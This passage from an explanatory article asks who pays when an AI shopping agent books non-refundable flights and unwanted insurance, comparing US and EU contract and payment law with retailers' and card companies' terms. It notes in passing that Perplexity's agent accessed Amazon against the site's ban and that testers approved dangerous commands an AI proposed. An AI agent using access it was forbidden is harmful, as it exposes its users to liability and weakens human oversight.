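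The traveller gave the agent a lot of discretion. Choosing between fares is part of booking a trip, and many people choose non-refundable ones, so the airline has a strong case for the $2,400. The $180 is more doubtful because insurance is a separate product, and "book a trip" doesn't obviously include it.

Agency law, which decides when one person's acts bind another, may not help the traveller much. It can bind someone who led the seller to believe an agent had authority, even if the agent had none. It also developed for human agents, and the American Law Institute's standard summary treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. If courts follow that literally, the program can't exceed its authority, and its misreading of the request counts as the traveller's own mistake.

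The airline might also have banned the agent. United Airlines has prohibited third-party agents from booking flights, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. In March 2026, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI agent had shopped on Amazon. According to Mondaq, the court found that the agent may have broken federal hacking law even though its users had authorised it, because Amazon had prohibited its access. The ruling concerns access to a website, so it doesn't determine whether a ticket bought despite such a ban is valid. But breaking the airline's rules weakens a traveller's case when asking it for a favour.

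### How a confirmation screen can remove the right to undo a mistake

Section 10 of UETA also lets an individual undo a mistaken purchase made through a seller's software if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They have to tell the seller promptly, return or destroy what they received as the seller instructs, and not have benefited from it. The seller can't remove this right in its terms.

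The seller can avoid the rule by showing a confirmation screen. The drafters intended this because they wanted to encourage safeguards. Their examples were a screen that sets out the whole order and a message requiring the buyer to accept again.

If the traveller books directly, types "3" instead of "2" for the number of tickets, and is charged immediately by the airline's site, they can probably undo the purchase under section 10. If the site first shows "3 tickets, $3,600" and they tap "confirm" without looking, they lose that right and can rely only on the general law of mistake, which protects them less. Under section 10, it doesn't matter whether they read the screen or whether most people would have noticed the error.

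The traveller whose agent chose the fare is even worse off, because this part of section 10 covers errors by individuals, and the drafters' comments leave most errors by software to the law of mistake. Under that law, if only the buyer was mistaken, the buyer generally has to show that the seller had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An airline that sells its cheapest fare has no reason to suspect a mistake.

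### Did the traveller authorise the payment?

US payment law protects customers from unauthorised charges, whether or not they have a contract with the seller. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that federal rules typically limit a customer's loss to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, if the customer gives the bank adequate notice. Card networks promise "zero liability", subject to conditions. The bank usually refunds the customer first. It may then recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback, which reverses the card payment, unless the merchant can show the payment was properly authorised.

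The definition of "unauthorised" is the traveller's main problem. Use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Under Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and bank transfers, a payment is not unauthorised if the customer gave the card or access code to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. According to the official commentary, the customer is fully liable even if that person goes beyond what the customer allowed. A customer who lends a relative a debit card for $50 of groceries therefore bears the loss if the relative spends $400.

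Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so a lawyer for the traveller could argue that software isn't a person and that the exclusion for borrowed cards doesn't apply. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer starts it. If the software isn't a person, a court might conclude that the traveller made the payment. The company that runs the agent could count as the person instead, but the traveller gave that company access, so the exclusion would probably apply.

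In practice, banks treat giving a card to an AI agent much like giving it to another person, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*. The traveller authorised the agent to pay, so the bank probably won't treat the $2,580 as unauthorised.

If the bank starts a chargeback, the airline may not know what to prove. Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, says a merchant might have to show either that it fulfilled the order as advertised or that the customer consented to the agent's purchase. The airline can easily prove the first, because it sold two genuine seats. The second requires evidence from the agent's side. A signed mandate could provide it, and a mandate that contains only the $3,000 limit supports the airline.

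### Europe's order button

European law puts more weight on what the buyer sees at the moment of ordering. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, an online seller must show the main features of the product and the total price directly before the consumer orders. The consumer must explicitly acknowledge that the order means paying. If they order by pressing a button, the button must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. A consumer isn't bound by an order placed through a button that breaks this rule.

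In January 2019, the Higher Regional Court in Munich applied these requirements to Amazon's Dash button, a small wireless device that reordered one product, such as washing powder, each time the customer pressed it. The customer chose the product in an app when setting up the device. A German consumer organisation sued, and the court ruled that the button was unlawful because it didn't carry the required label and customers didn't get the price and product details immediately before each order. Information in the app at set-up was not enough, partly because the price could change before the next press. Amazon said the decision was hostile to innovation and stopped customers from choosing a convenient service.

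A standing permission for a shopping agent is much like the Dash button, since the person makes choices once and later orders go through without a new screen. If courts apply the Munich reasoning strictly, European shoppers might not be bound by such orders. But the Dash button was the seller's device. An airline dealing with someone else's agent can display a correctly labelled button and every detail of the fare, all of which the agent can read before pressing the button. It is unsettled whether informing the software counts as informing its owner.

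The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts proposals for lawmakers, has published non-binding model rules for digital assistants in consumer contracts. They start from the principle that an assistant's acts count as those of the consumer who uses it, and add safeguards for the consumer.

The button rule applies to flights, but the usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase does not. Since June 2026, online sellers in the EU have had to provide a simple online function for using that right, which makes other purchases easier to cancel but doesn't help with the tickets. The traveller has a better chance of recovering the cost of the insurance. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a website selling flights must let customers opt in to travel insurance and can't include it by default. The traveller therefore has a good claim to the $180 if the agent left a pre-ticked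 box alone, but if the agent ticked the box itself, the seller can argue that the customer opted in.

European payment rules also require more than a general permission. When a customer authenticates an online payment, the bank normally has to show them the amount and the payee and tie the authentication code to both. If either changes, the code no longer works. A traveller who approves €2,580 for the airline is protected if someone changes the amount to €3,580 or the payee to a fraudster, but not if the €2,580 pays for the wrong kind of ticket. The bank's record that someone used the card doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment, which helps a traveller who never approved it but not one who approved it without reading.

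Sellers initiate some payments under a permission the customer gave earlier. The customer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the permission didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. A charge of €2,580 would be unlikely to qualify if the customer had set a budget of €3,000.

EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal would have given customers an unconditional right to refunds for payments started by the seller, as they already have for direct debits. That would protect people who give standing permissions, but it could also make many non-refundable purchases refundable.

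### What retailers and payment companies promise

Companies fill gaps in the law with their own terms. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) cover agents that both the customer and Target have approved, and count actions "within the scope of your approved permissions" as the customer's own. A later, broader sentence says that purchases by an agent "that you have authorized" are "considered transactions authorized by you". This sentence covers even purchases the customer never allowed if "that you have authorized" describes the agent, but it adds little if the phrase describes the purchases.

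Target requires customers to review their agent's activity and promptly report anything outside its permissions. In a dispute, Target will consider the permissions in effect at the time, the evidence of authorisation and the law, so the customer doesn't automatically bear the loss when an agent exceeds its permissions. It doesn't promise that an agent will "act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that customers can still return these purchases under Target's ordinary policy.

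Best Buy's terms also make customers responsible for their agents' activity, according to NDTV Profit. The company changed its terms in September 2026. According to *AI-generated content provided for convenience only*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such changes, agents must now identify themselves and must not imitate human behaviour, and Best Buy can block any of them without giving a reason. A customer who wants to start arbitration, a private alternative to court, must first send a personally signed notice with documents such as receipts and details of the interaction, which is a lot of work to dispute a $30 purchase.

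Stripe, a payments company, runs a wallet called Link that people can connect to an agent. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) make users responsible for their agent's purchases, including those that result from "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations" or differ from the user's instructions. The one exception is a technical failure by Stripe. Users also agree that purchases by a connected agent don't count as unauthorised under Link's own protection scheme.

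Link requires users to approve every purchase with a fingerprint or similar check, but its help page describes this as "only an approval of the proposed spend amount". A user who approves $50 for a blue shirt is still responsible if the agent buys a different shirt.

Link may refund a double charge, a payment the user believes is fraudulent, a purchase made after the user disconnected the agent, or one made without the required approval. Users have 120 days to ask, and Link pays no more than $500 per transaction. It won't consider cases where "the agent selects a different product, merchant, or option than you intended". It tells those users to contact the company that provides the agent. Even if Link made an exception for the trip, the traveller would still lose $2,080.

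NDTV Profit mentions Stripe alongside American Express as a company that protects agent purchases, but the two offer quite different protection. Stripe's free protection, which began with purchases through Meta's Muse, can cover accidental damage, loss and price drops, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026). Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* apply only to US residents and to items and digital subscriptions from eligible merchants, and an outside insurer pays the claims. The protection is much like the insurance that comes with some credit cards, and it apparently doesn't cover an agent buying the wrong item.

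American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the terms of the company's protection against incorrect purchases by AI agents. The protection applies to US credit cards and covers the full price plus other reasonable charges that result from the agent's error. American Express first announced it as a future benefit, and NDTV Profit reported in November 2026 that the company had introduced it. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider that covers such purchases.

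The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent the company the customer's "authenticated purchase intent", a record of what the customer approved. The purchase must differ from that record, and the customer must first try to return it, where possible. American Express may reject a claim if the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

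The result for the trip would depend on the record. A non-refundable fare fits "a trip under $3,000", so American Express would probably refuse the claim. The table compares this request with a more specific one, assuming the agent makes the same purchase.

| Possible source of a refund | "A trip under $3,000" | "Refundable flights under $3,000, no extras" |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, under US contract law | Probably none for the tickets | A better argument, but the airline had no reason to know about the request |
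| Bank, under US payment law | Probably none | Probably none, because the traveller gave the agent access |
| Link | None | None |
| American Express | Probably none | Probably all $2,580, if the agent is registered and sent the request |

Only American Express's terms make the outcome depend on how the request is worded. But few people specify details such as refund requirements in advance, and AP2 has no built-in constraint for refunds.

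Courts may be slow to settle these questions. Target and Stripe both require most US customers to resolve disputes through individual arbitration and rule out class actions, in which many customers sue together. Arbitrators' decisions don't bind courts, so thousands of people could have the same dispute without producing a precedent.

### Should a click move the loss to the buyer?

A recorded approval can defeat a claim under UETA's error rule and helps a merchant fight a chargeback, even if the customer never read the screen.

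There is a good case for holding buyers to their approvals. The traveller knew that their plans might change and could have asked for refundable tickets, while the airline had no way to know. The refundable tickets cost $450 more because the airline takes on the risk that passengers will cancel. If an agent's mistake were enough to cancel the cheaper tickets, anyone could buy them, wait to see whether their plans changed, and blame the agent if they did. Greenwood expects unclear rules to encourage this kind of false claim, which the payments industry calls friendly fraud. Sellers would raise prices for everyone, including careful buyers, to recover the cost of both careless purchases and false claims.

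The case against treating each approval as an informed decision starts from how people behave. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, and people in Yan's experiment approved many purchases they had earlier said they wouldn't want. Such a rule therefore makes people bear losses for predictable inattention. The company designs the screen, sees thousands of complaints and can fix the problem once for everybody.

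Suppose a wallet company handles a million purchases a year, agents get 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $20 to put right. With the current screen, customers catch 10% of the mistakes. A better screen that takes no longer to read would raise this to 50% and save customers $160,000 a year, so it would be worth building even if it cost the company $50,000 a year. But if customers bear the whole loss once they approve a purchase on either screen, the company saves nothing by building the better one. Its only reason to build it would be to keep customers who notice the mistakes.

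If the company pays for mistakes, customers who know they will get their money back have less reason to read the screen. With the better screen, 10,000 mistakes would still get through, at a cost of $200,000, or 20 cents per purchase. The company could add that to its fees, in effect selling customers insurance. But if customers went back to catching 10% of mistakes, the cost would rise to 36 cents. Leaving them with a small part of each loss, perhaps $5, would give them some reason to keep reading.

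Another option is to let an approval cover only what the screen made clear. The FTC took roughly this position in the in-app purchase cases, in which parents had entered a password on a screen that didn't mention the charge. Under this approach, a traveller who approved "Pay $2,580?" agreed only to the amount, while one who approved "These tickets are non-refundable. If you cancel, you get nothing back" would bear the loss. PYMNTS describes a system called the Legal Context Protocol that could help, because it records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent accepted. It also holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

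Customers can fail to read even a prominent warning, so someone would have to decide how clear a warning must be. Testing whether customers notice planted mistakes would help, but companies might prefer not to do this, because a company that knew most customers missed the word "non-refundable" would find it harder to rely on their approval.
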